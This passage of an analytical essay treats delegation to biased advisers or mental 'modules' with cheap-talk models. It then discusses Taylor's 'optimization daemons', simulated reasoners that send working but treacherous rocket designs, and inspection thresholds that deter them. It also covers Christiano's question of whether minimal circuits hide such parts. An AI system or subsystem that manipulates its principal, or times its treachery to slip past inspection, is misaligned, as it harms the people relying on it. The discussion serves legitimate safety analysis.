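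In practice she may never face such decisions, so she can tolerate more difference when the range of decisions is limited. The underconfident rain forecaster in the last section differed from the agent only in beliefs, but something similar happens with aims. Suppose the module knows exactly what a box holds but overvalues opening it by 1, so that it opens any box worth more than −1. If the contents are equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, an agent who delegates expects 2.475, compared with 2.5 from an unbiased module and 0 on her own. The bias reduces the value of the module's information by 1 per cent. If the contents instead lie between −1 and 1, the same module opens every box, and the agent gains nothing from its knowledge.

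The agent should compare the size of the module's bias with what is usually at stake. If she knows only how probable each decision is, the paper has her add up the expected losses from her own errors and from the module's. An error is accepting a gamble that loses or refusing one that wins. If she and the module would face the same decisions, she should delegate when the module's expected losses are no greater than her own. A module with a wider reach would face different decisions, which complicates the comparison. On this test, a buyer whose unease responds a little too strongly to embarrassment could reasonably let it decide which business dinners to attend, but not let it decide everything.

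### When the module chooses its words

The module in the box example only states which act it prefers. A human adviser with his own aims might instead choose his words for their effect. Suppose the buyer's module makes plans and manipulates her, as David Pears thought some parts of a mind do.

She has bought the business and must decide how much cash to keep in reserve. As far as she can tell, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000. The module knows the right amount but prefers a reserve $10,000 larger. If *x* is the right reserve and *a* is the one she chooses, both as fractions of $100,000, her loss is (*a* − *x*)² and the module's loss is (*a* − *x* − 0.1)².

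Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a better-informed sender advising a receiver who then acts. Economists call such advice cheap talk when the words have no direct effect on the sender's payoff and bind nobody. In a standard illustration, the state is uniformly distributed and losses are squared. Ottaviani (2000) works through this case for financial advisers in *The Economics of Advice*.

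The module cannot report *x* and be believed. If the buyer believed its figures, it would do better by reporting *x* + 0.1. If she subtracted 0.1 to compensate, it would do better by reporting *x* + 0.2. Whatever rule she uses to recover the exact amount, the module gains by sending a report that she would interpret as a slightly higher amount.

The module can still inform the agent if its reports are vague. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender (here, the module) in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

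With a bias of 0.1 the module can use two messages, "low" and "high". Let *c* be the cut between them. If the buyer hears "low", she knows that *x* lies between 0 and *c*, and her best choice is the midpoint, *c*/2. If she hears "high", her best choice is (1 + *c*)/2. For the module to have no reason to misreport, it must be indifferent between the two messages when *x* is exactly *c*. Its favourite reserve is then *c* + 0.1, which must lie halfway between her two possible choices:

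*c* + 0.1 = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = ¼ + *c*/2, so *c* = 0.3.

The buyer therefore keeps $15,000 when she hears "low" and $65,000 when she hears "high". The module prefers a reserve of $65,000 to one of $15,000 when the right amount is above $30,000, and prefers $15,000 when it is below, so it reports truthfully in both cases.

The buyer learns more from "low", which narrows the right amount to a range of $30,000, than from "high", which leaves a range of $70,000, because the module has an incentive to exaggerate. A third message is impossible with this bias. The same indifference condition requires each interval to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4, and three such intervals do not fit between 0 and 1.

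This is the most informative equilibrium, but the two sides may not reach it. There is always another equilibrium in which the module's words carry no information and the buyer ignores them.

### The price of being able to override

The buyer's expected loss depends on how she uses the module. Without advice she keeps $50,000 in reserve, and her expected loss is the variance of a uniform distribution, 1/12, or about 0.083. With advice that she may override, it is the average variance within the two intervals:

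(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031.

If she delegates, the module always chooses *x* + 0.1, and she loses 0.1² = 0.01 every time. The square roots of these losses give her typical error, which is about $29,000 when she decides alone, $17,600 with advice and $10,000 with delegation.

So the buyer does best by letting a module that she knows to be biased decide for her, although every reserve it picks is too large. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask for his advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. The right to override changes what the adviser is willing to tell her. If the module named an exact figure, the buyer would use it to choose a reserve that suits the module's aims less well. The module therefore keeps its advice vague,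 and she loses more from the vagueness than she would have lost from the bias by letting it decide.

The module is also worse off with advice. Its expected loss is about 0.041, compared with zero if she delegated, because her imprecision hurts it too and it fails to move her average reserve above $50,000. If the two could make a binding agreement, both would choose delegation.

| Module's bias | Loss without advice | Loss with advice and a right to override | Loss from delegating |
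|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

As the two sides' aims converge, advice does worse relative to delegation. When the bias shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss from delegating falls a hundredfold, but the loss with advice falls only about ninefold, because even a small bias makes the module's advice noticeably less precise. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the module can't communicate anything, but the buyer still does better to delegate until the bias is a little larger.

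Delegation stops helping the agent once the module's bias reaches 1/(2√3), or about 0.29, which is her typical error when she decides without advice. If the bias is larger than that, she should keep the decision and choose the middle of the range.

The threshold therefore depends on how much she already knows. If her accountant had narrowed the right reserve to a range of $30,000, her typical error when deciding alone would be about $8,700. A module with a bias of $10,000 would then do worse than she would, even though it knows the exact amount.

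This is consistent with the last section, where an agent gained by keeping the right to override Alice, the weather forecaster. Alice's forecasts were the same whether or not anyone could overrule her, and Good's theorem also takes the evidence as fixed. But in the model of strategic advice, the evidence gets worse if the agent is free to use it as she likes.

### Limits fixed in advance

The buyer can improve on full delegation by limiting the module's choices beforehand. Ottaviani, following Bengt Holmström, gives the best limit for this case, which is to let the module choose any reserve up to 1 − *b*, where *b* is its bias. Here the cap is $90,000. Without it, the module would ask for more than $90,000 whenever the right amount was above $80,000. The average of the amounts between $80,000 and $100,000 is $90,000, so $90,000 is her best single choice for those cases. The cap cuts her expected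 loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087.

The cap matters more when the bias is larger. At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than deciding alone, but delegation with a cap of 0.7 has an expected loss of only 0.054. Capped delegation is better than deciding alone for any bias below 0.5.

A cap differs from a right to override because it doesn't depend on what the module recommends. With a right to override, a buyer who sees the module pick $60,000 can work out that the right amount is $50,000 and will be tempted to reduce the reserve. A module that foresaw this would not pick $60,000, and the two would be back to "low" and "high". Dessein found that even a veto, which lets the principal reject a proposal but not substitute her own, typically lowers her expected utility unless the conflict is extreme.

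The buyer again needs an outside arrangement to bind herself. For example, she could give her bank a standing instruction to set aside whatever figure she names on the first morning, up to $90,000, and to ignore any later call. If she can't arrange that, she can't delegate, and so she can't achieve the 0.01 in the table.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Keeping the right to override is a disadvantage in the reserve problem because the buyer chooses an amount. The argument doesn't hold for her choice about whether to sign, because she had only two options.

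In the earlier box example, the contents are equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and the module knows the contents but values opening the box by 1 too much. Suppose it recommends opening whenever the contents are above −1. The contents then average 4.5 when it recommends opening and −5.5 when it recommends leaving the box shut, so the agent should follow both recommendations. Since the module always gets the choice it prefers, it has no reason to misreport. The agent's expected payoff is 2.475, the same as if she had delegated the decision, and she keeps the right to decide.

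Sometimes one of the two recommendations isn't worth following, as with the module that added 4 or subtracted 3. In that case, an agent who ignores the advice does at least as well as one who delegates. So in a choice between two acts, the agent loses nothing by keeping the right to override if she has no relevant information that the module lacks and if she and the module settle on the most informative way of communicating. The buyer can keep the right to overrule her unease about signing even if that unease is as calculating as Pears supposes.

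### How people behave when they advise each other

The model of strategic advice assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias, the sender knows the truth, lying carries no penalty, and each side works out what the other will do. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested how managers and workers behave in a laboratory game in which their aims differ only some of the time. The worker knew which of four situations had arisen, and the manager wanted to pick the best of three projects. The same project was best for both in three of the situations, but in the fourth the manager's best project was the worker's worst. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then choose, or let the worker choose from a list of permitted projects.

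Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted. Their messages were more informative than the pure-strategy equilibria predict. Managers who delegated permitted fewer projects when conflict was more likely, as theory recommends. But managers' choice between asking and delegating had no significant steady relationship with the likelihood of conflict, and they often kept the decision for themselves.

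Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of managers who take messages at face value can give strategic workers a reason to keep sending informative messages. They do not conclude that workers are generally honest or managers generally naive. Their experiment also differs from Dessein's main case, because the conflict of interest depended on information only the worker had. The manager could not tell how far the worker's interests differed from hers on a given occasion, much as the agent with the box could not tell whether the module added 4 or subtracted 3. In such cases, either advice or full delegation can be better in theory.

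Ottaviani had shown that a few literal-minded receivers can have a strong effect. Suppose the module expects the buyer to decode its report with probability *p* and to act on it literally otherwise. It can report exactly *x* + *b*/(1 − *p*). With a bias of 0.1 and *p* at one half, it adds 0.2. It has no reason to add more, because a literal buyer would then overshoot even the reserve the module prefers. A buyer who decodes the report subtracts 0.2 and loses nothing, while a literal one loses 0.04. So a person who acts on her hunches without thinking on half of her days loses 0.02 on average, if the module can't tell which days those are. That is less than the 0.031 she would lose by thinking carefully every day, but more than the 0.01 she would lose by delegating.

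Lying costs can have a similar effect. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* drops the assumption that false reports are free. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite its result that these costs can improve the flow of information and may make advice more attractive relative to delegation.

Other models drop the assumption that the adviser already knows the answer. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert chooses what to learn. He learns which action is best for himself if he has the power to decide, but if he can only advise, he sometimes learns things that are equally useful to both sides, and advice can then be better than delegation. Ball and Gao (2023) study an adviser who must put effort into getting information, and find conditions under which a principal would rather delegate to a slightly biased adviser than to an unbiased one. Their best set of permitted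 decisions excludes those close to the one the adviser would have favoured before learning anything, which makes staying ignorant less attractive to him. These effects, like the gain from delegation that Aghion and Tirole found, probably don't arise when the module is a hunch.

### A module that does not anticipate the agent

Nothing about the buyer's unease suggests that the process behind it predicts how she will respond. If it doesn't, the central assumption of the strategic model fails. The argument that the right to override makes advice vaguer then fails too, because a module that doesn't choose its report for its effect has no reason to make the report vague.

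Suppose that the module produces the figure that suits its own aims, which is always $10,000 too high. When it produces $60,000, the buyer keeps $50,000, which is the right amount. Her loss is now 0 if she can override the module and 0.01 if she delegates to it. This reverses the ranking, so she should correct the module every time, as she would correct a thermometer that reads two degrees too high.

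To do this, she still has to know the bias. Her loss is the square of the error in her estimate of it, so she does better than by delegating as long as her estimate is between 0 and twice the true bias. If she knows only that the module is equally likely to be $10,000 too high or too low, she has nothing to subtract and may as well take the figure as it stands, unless it is so extreme that only one direction of bias could explain it.

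The opposite imbalance, in which the adviser anticipates the client's response but she does not decode his advice, is more dangerous. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model it in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. The paper focuses on clients who may also consult an AI assistant, but its result for those who never do is relevant here. Such a client treats a recommendation as an honest but noisy measurement and averages it with her own prior estimate. An adviser who knows the weights can exaggerate by just enough to bring her to his target. Suppose the right reserve is $60,000, the buyer's own estimate is $50,000, and the module prefers $70,000. If she gives its figure and her own equal weight, it recommends $90,000. She then settles on $70,000, believing she has compromised, although she would have ended up with the same reserve by delegating the choice to the module.

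A module's reports can also change without planning. If feelings that influence a person's behaviour tend to grow stronger, and those she discounts fade, an accurate correction for them will become wrong over time.

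## Can it be rational to take advice that is known to be harmful?

The buyer in the last section was right to delegate to a module that always kept $10,000 too much in reserve. Jessica Taylor's February 2017 post *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes a module that does its agent more damage. An agent wants a rocket that will reach Neptune. She can work out a design herself, or she can simulate an alien civilisation and ask it for one. The civilisation has its own aims, and a working rocket might help it achieve them, so it has a reason to send her a design that works. But the design may also include robots that will pursue the civilisation's aims instead of hers.

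Taylor calls such a part a *daemon*. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* gives humans as an example, because natural selection favours reproduction but produced creatures whose goals no longer reliably lead to it. Taylor wrote the post while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI. The post was motivated by the worry that an AI might develop daemons, but her model applies to any agent that runs a process with aims of its own.

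### A rocket that works but serves someone else

In the model, a design is a string of binary digits. One function measures how successful the rocket is at reaching Neptune, and another measures how treacherous it is. The agent cares about both, but more about success. The module sends her a message, and then she picks a design.

Suppose, for example, that a working rocket is worth 1 to both the agent and the module, and that treachery subtracts 0.5 for the agent and adds 0.5 for the module.

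| Outcome | Worth to the agent | Worth to the module |
|---|---|---|
| Working, clean rocket | 1 | 1 |
| Working, treacherous rocket | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| No working rocket | 0 | 0 |

Taylor makes the problem precise with a hash function, which turns any string into a scrambled one. The output is quick to compute, but finding an input that gives a particular kind of output takes a very long search. A design is a string that works if its hash starts with 100 zeros and is treacherous if its own first digit is 1. The agent starts out not knowing which strings work. Suppose the module knows two working designs, one clean and one treacherous.

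Without the module, a guessed design has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of working, or about one in 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the agent's expected utility from guessing is practically zero. A machine that tested a trillion designs a second would need about 40 billion years on average to find one that works.

However, she can easily check a design by computing one hash and looking at one digit. If the module sends the treacherous string, she can be certain that the rocket will work and that it will betray her. She should still build it, since 0.5 is more than nothing.

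She can't repair the design either. If she changes the first digit from 1 to 0, the new string's hash almost certainly won't start with 100 zeros. The buyer with the cash reserve could subtract $10,000 from a figure she knew was too high, but this agent has to accept both the harm and the benefit, or neither.

### Worse than what?

The treacherous design leaves the agent 0.5 worse off than the clean one the module withheld, but 0.5 better off than having no advice. The definition of harm given at the start compares acting on advice with acting without it, so by that definition the design doesn't harm her. She has a reason to look for a more honest adviser, but not to go without a rocket if there isn't one.

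The answer depends on how much harm the treachery does and on what she can do alone. If the treachery reduced her payoff by 1.5, building the rocket would leave her at −0.5, and she should decline. If her own engineers could build a clean rocket that worked with probability 0.6, she should override the module, because an expected 0.6 is more than the certain 0.5 she would get by following it. An agent who depends heavily on a module has to put up with more treachery than one who could nearly manage without it.

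Advice can also harm an agent by the stricter definition and still be worth following once she has it. Before the business buyer felt uneasy, signing was worth 25 to her. Suppose her unease is uninformative but makes her so nervous that she would bargain badly and pay 40 more. Signing is now worth −15 and walking away is worth 0, so she should follow her unease and walk away. She ends up 25 worse off than if she had never felt it, so she can rationally follow the advice and still wish she had never received it.

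It can be rational for her to take advice she knows is harmful because the module that gives it has also changed her options. She should compare following the advice with her best remaining alternative, which may be sending her lawyer to negotiate. If the lawyer could get the original price, signing would again be worth 25, and she should override the unease.

Paying a blackmailer may similarly be a victim's best remaining choice, but it also makes blackmail worth attempting. Whether an agent should accept a treacherous rocket may depend on how her willingness to accept one affects what the module sends.

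### Why the agent's decision theory matters

Taylor stipulates that the agents in her model use causal decision theory. She gives no reason for this assumption, but the outcome depends on it. By the time the agent reads the message, the module has already sent it, and rejecting the design won't produce a clean one. An agent who considers only the effects of her actions therefore compares 0.5 for building the rocket with almost nothing for rejecting the design, and builds the rocket. The module predicts that the agent will build whichever working design it sends, so it sends the one that is worth 1.5 to it.

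Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one will do it, recommends the same choice at this stage. The agent has already read the design, so if she learned that she will reject it, she would learn only that she won't have a rocket.

The result can differ under theories such as functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose one policy covering every message she might receive. If the module predicts her policy, an agent whose policy is to reject treacherous designs will tend to receive clean ones. But if a treacherous design arrives anyway, her policy requires her to give up 0.5, even though nothing she does can now improve the message.

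### Refusing treacherous designs in advance

An agent who uses causal decision theory can get the same benefit if she commits herself before running the simulation. Taylor doesn't discuss this, but it follows from her model with the payoffs in the table. Suppose the agent first installs software that refuses to build any design whose first digit is 1, and she can't remove it. If the module knows this, it must choose between a clean rocket, worth 1 to it, and no rocket. It sends the clean design, and she gets 1 instead of 0.5.

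Binding herself works here because it changes the message the module sends. Like the cap on the buyer's cash reserve, it is a limit fixed in advance. Merely keeping the right to reject a treacherous design achieves nothing, because the module knows she won't want to use it.

For the same reason, the agent needs some way, beyond a private resolution, to hold herself to the refusal when breaking it would gain her 0.5. The module must also find out about the commitment and believe it. An agent who controls the simulation can tell the module anything, but this control may make the module less likely to believe her.

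The module must also want a rocket even if the rocket carries no robots. If it cares only about treachery, it has no reason to send a clean design. Suppose the agent isn't sure what the module wants. Let *q* be her credence that it would respond to a commitment by sending a clean design, and suppose that it would otherwise send a treacherous one, which she would have to reject. Binding herself is worth *q* and staying free is worth 0.5, so she should bind herself only if *q* is above 0.5. The milder the treachery, the higher *q* must be, because she gives up more by rejecting a treacherous rocket. If treachery reduced the rocket's value by only 0.1, accepting it would leave her with 0.9, and *q* would have to be above 0.9.

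The hash example also makes treachery unusually easy to see. With a real rocket, the agent might miss the robots. Suppose her inspection catches a treacherous design with probability *d* and never rejects a clean one. A treacherous design is worth (1 − *d*) × 1.5 to the module, and a clean one is worth 1. The module prefers to send the clean design if *d* is greater than one third, so inspection can deter treacherous designs even if it would miss most of them.

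Below that threshold, the commitment makes the agent worse off. If *d* is 0.2, treachery is worth 1.2 to the module on average, so the module goes ahead with it. She rejects one treacherous design in five and builds the other four, for an average of 0.4. Without the commitment, she would have built all of them and got 0.5 from each. If she can't detect treachery at all, the commitment makes no difference, because she never carries it out.

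The threshold rises with the module's gain from treachery. If the module gained 4 instead of 0.5, a treacherous rocket would be worth 5 to it, and it would accept up to an 80 per cent risk of getting nothing. She would therefore need to catch more than 80 per cent of treacherous rockets.

### Would an ideal agent need the advice?

Taylor mainly wanted to question how an agent could get into this position at all. The agent is running the module herself, so it is strange that she would design better rockets by thinking about someone else thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

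The information consists of *logical facts*, which calculation alone can settle, such as whether a particular string has a hash starting with 100 zeros. When the agent simulates the module, every calculation it makes also takes place inside her. Taylor argues that she should in principle be able to learn whatever logical facts the module knows. If she could observe what it observes, she would ignore its message and pick the best design herself, so the module could not manipulate her. In the hash example, she would see both strings, build the clean rocket and get 1.

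The agent does badly in the example only because the module can see the two strings and she can't. Taylor finds this assumption odd if the agent is supposed to be ideal. The example also doesn't explain how the module got the strings. If it found them by searching, the search ran on the agent's own computer, and the clean string must have passed through that computer's memory. If the module got them from somewhere else, it is unclear why the agent couldn't get them there too.

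This argument goes further than the earlier point that a bare recommendation can be worth less than the information behind it. It implies that an ideal agent never has to settle for a bare recommendation from a part of herself, because she can access the information behind it, whereas a human adviser could withhold that information from her.

Even some carefully designed reasoning methods fall short of this ideal. Taylor's example is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by running a market in which small programs trade on them. A trader can in effect have the result of a calculation before the market as a whole does. At first the algorithm can use that result only through the trader's bets, much as the agent can learn about rockets only through the module's message.

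Taylor thinks it might be possible to design an algorithm that learns from every logical fact computed while it runs, so that no part knows anything the whole does not. She sees one main obstacle. For some facts, the cheapest method of calculation might be to simulate agents whose values differ from one's own, even though the facts aren't about those agents, and it might be impossible to learn the facts directly from the simulated agents' thoughts.

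Suppose the best method of designing rockets required a mind with a different goal from the agent's. The agent could not then design rockets equally well without creating a rival. This would count against the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.

### The cost of extracting the facts

In a reply under the post, one commenter considers an agent with limited time. Solving a problem of size *n* exactly might take her a number of steps proportional to 2ⁿ, while a method she only partly understands approximates the answer in about *n*² steps, with a small bias of unknown direction. The commenter suggests that she could reasonably treat such a method as a hostile agent acting on logical facts she doesn't have.

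For a problem of size 50, a computer that takes a million steps a second would need about 36 years to run a method that takes 2⁵⁰ steps, and less than a hundredth of a second to run one that takes 50² steps. An agent who refused to use the fast method until she had checked its answer with the slow one would gain nothing from the fast method.

Another comment defends Taylor's argument. The agent must have some reason to believe the fast method approximates the right answer, and whatever gives her that reason probably also lets her learn the facts the method has found. The reply was that this is likely, but learning those facts might take just as unreasonably long. A further comment suggests that extracting the information is probably possible but conflicts with making the whole algorithm efficient.

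These replies leave the argument intact for an agent with unlimited time, but any other agent has to give something up to extract what the module knows. In the rocket example, extracting the clean string would raise the agent's payoff from 0.5 to 1, so she should give up at most 0.5 to get it. If extraction would take more than that, she should accept the treacherous design, even though the clean one is stored somewhere in her own machinery. If she can make the module send the clean string by binding herself, she has no reason to give up anything for extraction.

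Unlike the module in the rocket example, the fast method in the comment has a small bias and no known aims. Treating it as hostile is a precaution, but the agent loses a lot if this leads it to discard answers that are nearly always right.

### Guarding against one's own parts

Twelve days after her first post, Taylor published *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*. She still thought her earlier argument held in some cases, but no longer in every case. An efficient agent may divide its goal into smaller ones and hand them to parts of itself, which divide them again. At each step, a part may end up with a goal that doesn't serve the whole. Taylor concluded that maximally efficient agents would have some harmful parts and spend resources guarding against them.

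The payoffs in the table show why guarding can be worthwhile. Suppose the agent needs 100 rockets, and inspecting a design lowers her payoff by 0.1 but always reveals treachery. Without inspections, she gets 100 treacherous rockets, worth 50 in total. If she commits to inspecting a random 35 of the 100 designs and rejecting any treacherous ones she finds, each treacherous design has a 35 per cent chance of being caught. That is just over the threshold of one third, so the module sends clean designs. Her total payoff is then 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

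She has to keep paying for the inspections to deter the module, even though all 35 will find nothing and she may conclude that they are a waste of money. If she stops and the module notices, the treacherous designs will return.

With many layers of parts, the work of guarding against them may grow quickly. Taylor compared the problem to a society in which the world guards against its nations, each nation against its cities, and so on down. If each layer's guarding adds 10 per cent to all the work below it, seven layers nearly double the total work, and 25 layers multiply it by almost 11. At some point, an agent would do better to accept a little treachery from its parts than to keep adding guards.

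Taylor also argued that these drawbacks need not put an agent at a disadvantage against its own parts, because a part that takes over has parts of its own and must guard against them or lose control in turn. She compared this to cancer in whales. A cancer can overcome one whale, but it can't then gather food, and any other organism able to live as a whale does would also need defences against cancer. She described the argument as informal. Even if it is correct, an individual agent's interests can still suffer in the meantime, just as a whale that gets cancer still dies.

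### Is a harmful module ever the shortest way?

An agent would never, in principle, need a harmful module if she could always get its useful work from something simpler with no aims of its own. Paul Christiano poses a version of this problem in *Open question* (2018). He imagines searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then using it to predict the future. The search might turn up an algorithm with goals of its own that predicts well only because good predictors survive. In different circumstances, it might make "predictions" that serve its goals at the user's expense.

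Christiano asks whether this could happen if one always picked the smallest *Boolean circuit* that solves the problem. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logical operations, and its size is roughly the number of operations. He suspects that the smallest circuit would not contain such a part. If a circuit included complicated reasoning about whether to predict well, one could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to predict badly.

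A related argument draws on Taylor's. If the module solves the problem, it contains the calculation that solves it, and a circuit that does only that calculation should be smaller. Christiano calls this an easy version of the extraction problem. Because the smallest circuit is the smallest of all possible circuits, his question covers every way of extracting the useful work, including ways nobody could find in practice.

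This assumes that the useful work can be separated from the unwanted aims, which is far from obvious in the case of evolution. A person's ability to find food and raise children depends on wanting many things besides having descendants. It's hard to see what one could remove and still have a creature that was just as good at reproducing.

Christiano himself points out that the parts of a calculation may be extremely tangled. In the worst case, the module is cryptographically obfuscated, meaning someone has rewritten it so that it still works but nobody can efficiently discover how. No efficient procedure can then turn the module into a smaller circuit that lacks the unwanted part, so a proof that the smallest circuit is safe would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it.

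Such a proof would not help the agent with the rocket, who already knows that clean, working designs exist but can't find one. Christiano doesn't claim that the question matters much directly either, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity instead of selecting only for efficient computation. He hoped that answering it would produce ideas useful for harder problems. A later commenter credits the post with prompting work that gave "a promising framework for a negative answer" to the question in its title, meaning that even minimal circuits might not be safe.

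### Do minds contain parts like this?

Some people doubt that a well-built mind would develop treacherous parts. One reader of Taylor's second post pointed to the human visual system, which does a lot of processing that nobody can inspect but doesn't seem to attempt a takeover. It makes mistakes, as optical illusions show, but attributing them to a part with its own agenda explains nothing.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* lists conditions under which an AI might avoid the problem. The AI might be searching among solutions too simple to contain a reasoner with goals, such as small neural networks with few layers. It might understand the danger well enough to avoid creating separate reasoners, or it might create only parts that share all of its goals and safety properties. But Arbital warns that a rule against one type of harmful part may lead the search to a similar type that the rule doesn't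 cover.

A part can also have its own goal without having lasting plans. When the buyer spends an hour checking the accounts, she aims only to get the figures right and makes no plans to become an accountant. A process with a limited task and limited time has much less opportunity to betray the agent than a civilisation that wants robots on Neptune.

This doubt matters because an agent who binds herself to refuse treacherous designs benefits only if the module anticipates the refusal and changes what it sends. If the harm comes from a process that can't anticipate anything, the next design will be just as harmful whatever she has resolved, and each refusal leaves her 0.5 worse off. She should then accept any design that leaves her better off than she would be on her own.

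## What changes when the module can do things the agent cannot?

The civilisation in the rocket example could only send a design, and the rocket couldn't fly until the agent built it. Other modules can act on their own. While the buyer negotiates, her unease can make her frown or blush, and the seller may respond to her face before she speaks. An agent with a module like this needs to know what the module knows, what it can do, and whether the agent can still stop it.

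### Asking first, acting unless stopped, acting regardless

Some modules can take effect only through the agent's actions. If the buyer's unease inclines her to leave the room, nothing happens until she stands up, so she can override it just by staying in her chair.

Other modules act unless the agent stops them. The buyer frowns without meaning to, but she can stop once she notices. To overrule such a module, the agent has to interrupt or undo what it does, and she may be too late because the seller may already have seen the frown.

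She can't stop a blush. She can only prepare for it, by negotiating over the phone, or limit the damage afterwards, by remarking on how hot the room is. She has in effect delegated blushing to the module, whether or not she meant to.

The best arrangement for an agent depends on how much harm a bad action would do her. Suppose 70 per cent of a module's actions would each be worth 4 to her and the rest would each be worth −6. She can tell good actions from bad ones, but only slowly. If the module waits for her permission, she blocks every bad action, but the delay halves the value of the good ones. If it acts unless stopped, she catches half of the bad actions in time.

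| Arrangement | Her average if a bad action costs 6 | Her average if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The module needs permission | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| It acts unless she stops it | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| She cannot stop it | 1.0 | −3.2 |

When the module's mistakes are mild, the agent does best to let it act first and interrupt it when she can, but when they are severe, she should make it ask before acting.

An agent may lose a lot by stopping a module. Aghion and Tirole use the term contingent delegation for cases where a subordinate starts a project without approval and the boss can reverse it later, but only at a large loss. Suppose she would lose 4 by reversing the project, and she discovers that another would have been worth 2 more to her. She keeps the subordinate's project. If the other project would have been worth 10 more, she reverses the decision and gains 6. If the subordinate had needed her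 approval, she would have overruled him both times. Aghion and Tirole compare this to a country that can remove its president only by impeachment.

### Three boxes or five

A module that can do more than the agent may also face different decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* isolates this effect with two parties who have the same beliefs and aims. Each opens a box unless it expects a loss, and a closed box is worth 0. The agent can open three boxes, and the module can open five.

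| Box | Equally likely contents | Mean | Choice | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Module only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Module only |

Each party faces one of its boxes at random. The agent expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67 if she keeps the decision and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9 if she delegates. She should delegate because the module can reach better boxes, even though it knows nothing she doesn't. She would still gain if it kept up to 1.23 per box for itself.

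Suppose there is a sixth box, worth −20 to the agent, that only the module can open and that it will open. Her average from delegating becomes (9.5 − 20)/6 = −1.75, so she should keep her three modest boxes.

A module that shared her aims and knew what was in the sixth box would leave it shut, and she would average about 1.58. So the box hurts her only because the module opens it. The module may have other aims, or it may work like a reflex and never compare the options. If she could forbid that one box, she should delegate everything else. If she could only try to stop the module as it reached for the box, she would have to succeed at least 72.5 per cent of the time for delegation to be worthwhile. Delegation would also be worthwhile if the sixth box turned up less than about one time in 18.

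The averages apply when opening a new box means not opening an old one. Suppose boxes 4 and 5 were worth only 0.1 each. The module's average would fall to 0.44, and the agent should not delegate, although no box the module opens has a negative average. The poor new boxes would make the module less likely to open the good one. If the module could open every box instead of one at random, she should compare totals and delegate, because 2.2 is more than 2. Because new options can displace better ones, even an agent who would let the module make any decision the two of them share, as Theorem 3.4 allows under its strict condition, might refuse to let it choose from its own wider range.

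An agent can also gain by following a hostile module if all the module's options are better for her than anything she can do herself. Suppose she can get at most 2 on her own, and the module must choose between an option worth 3 to her and one worth 5. Even if the module wants to hurt her, she gets at least 3 by following it. The paper makes this point about options in general and adds that wider reach can also make things much worse.

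Sometimes the only thing stopping an agent from taking an action is that she has never thought of it. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) studies a learner that starts out unaware of some of its possible actions. An expert watches, and if the learner does badly enough, the expert mentions an action that would have been better. This gives the learner both a new option and a reason to use it. Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert is cooperative and never wrong. If the agent with the boxes had simply overlooked boxes 4 and 5, the module would only need to mention them. She could then open them herself and get the 1.9 without giving the module access to the sixth box. Telling her about a blush wouldn't help in this way, because knowing about a blush doesn't let her produce or prevent one.

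### Why overruling can leave a boss worse informed

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who keeps formal authority approves whatever her subordinate proposes when only he is informed, which gives him real authority. If she looks into projects more often, she takes back real authority but also changes how hard he works.

His expected payoff is

*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g(e)*,

where *E* is the chance that she is informed, *e* is the chance that he is, *b* is what his favourite project is worth to him, and *βb* is what hers is worth to him on average. The cost of his effort is *g(e)*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and his knowledge makes no difference. Each small increase in his chance of being informed is therefore worth only (1 − *E*)*b* to him, and the more often she can overrule him, the less reason he has to find anything out.

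This effect can be large enough to make her investigations self-defeating. Suppose his favourite project is worth 1 to him and his effort costs *e*²/2, so that he chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. Her own favourite project is worth 1 to her, and his is worth 0.8 to her on average. If she never investigates, he always learns the payoffs and she gets 0.8. If she is informed 40 per cent of the time, he is informed only 60 per cent of the time, and she gets

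0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.688.

She has worked harder and ended up with less, even before counting her effort. To do better than a boss who never looks, she would need to be informed more than 75 per cent of the time. This result depends on how well his projects suit her. If they were worth only 0.4 to her, she would gain from every increase in her own information, before counting the effort of getting it.

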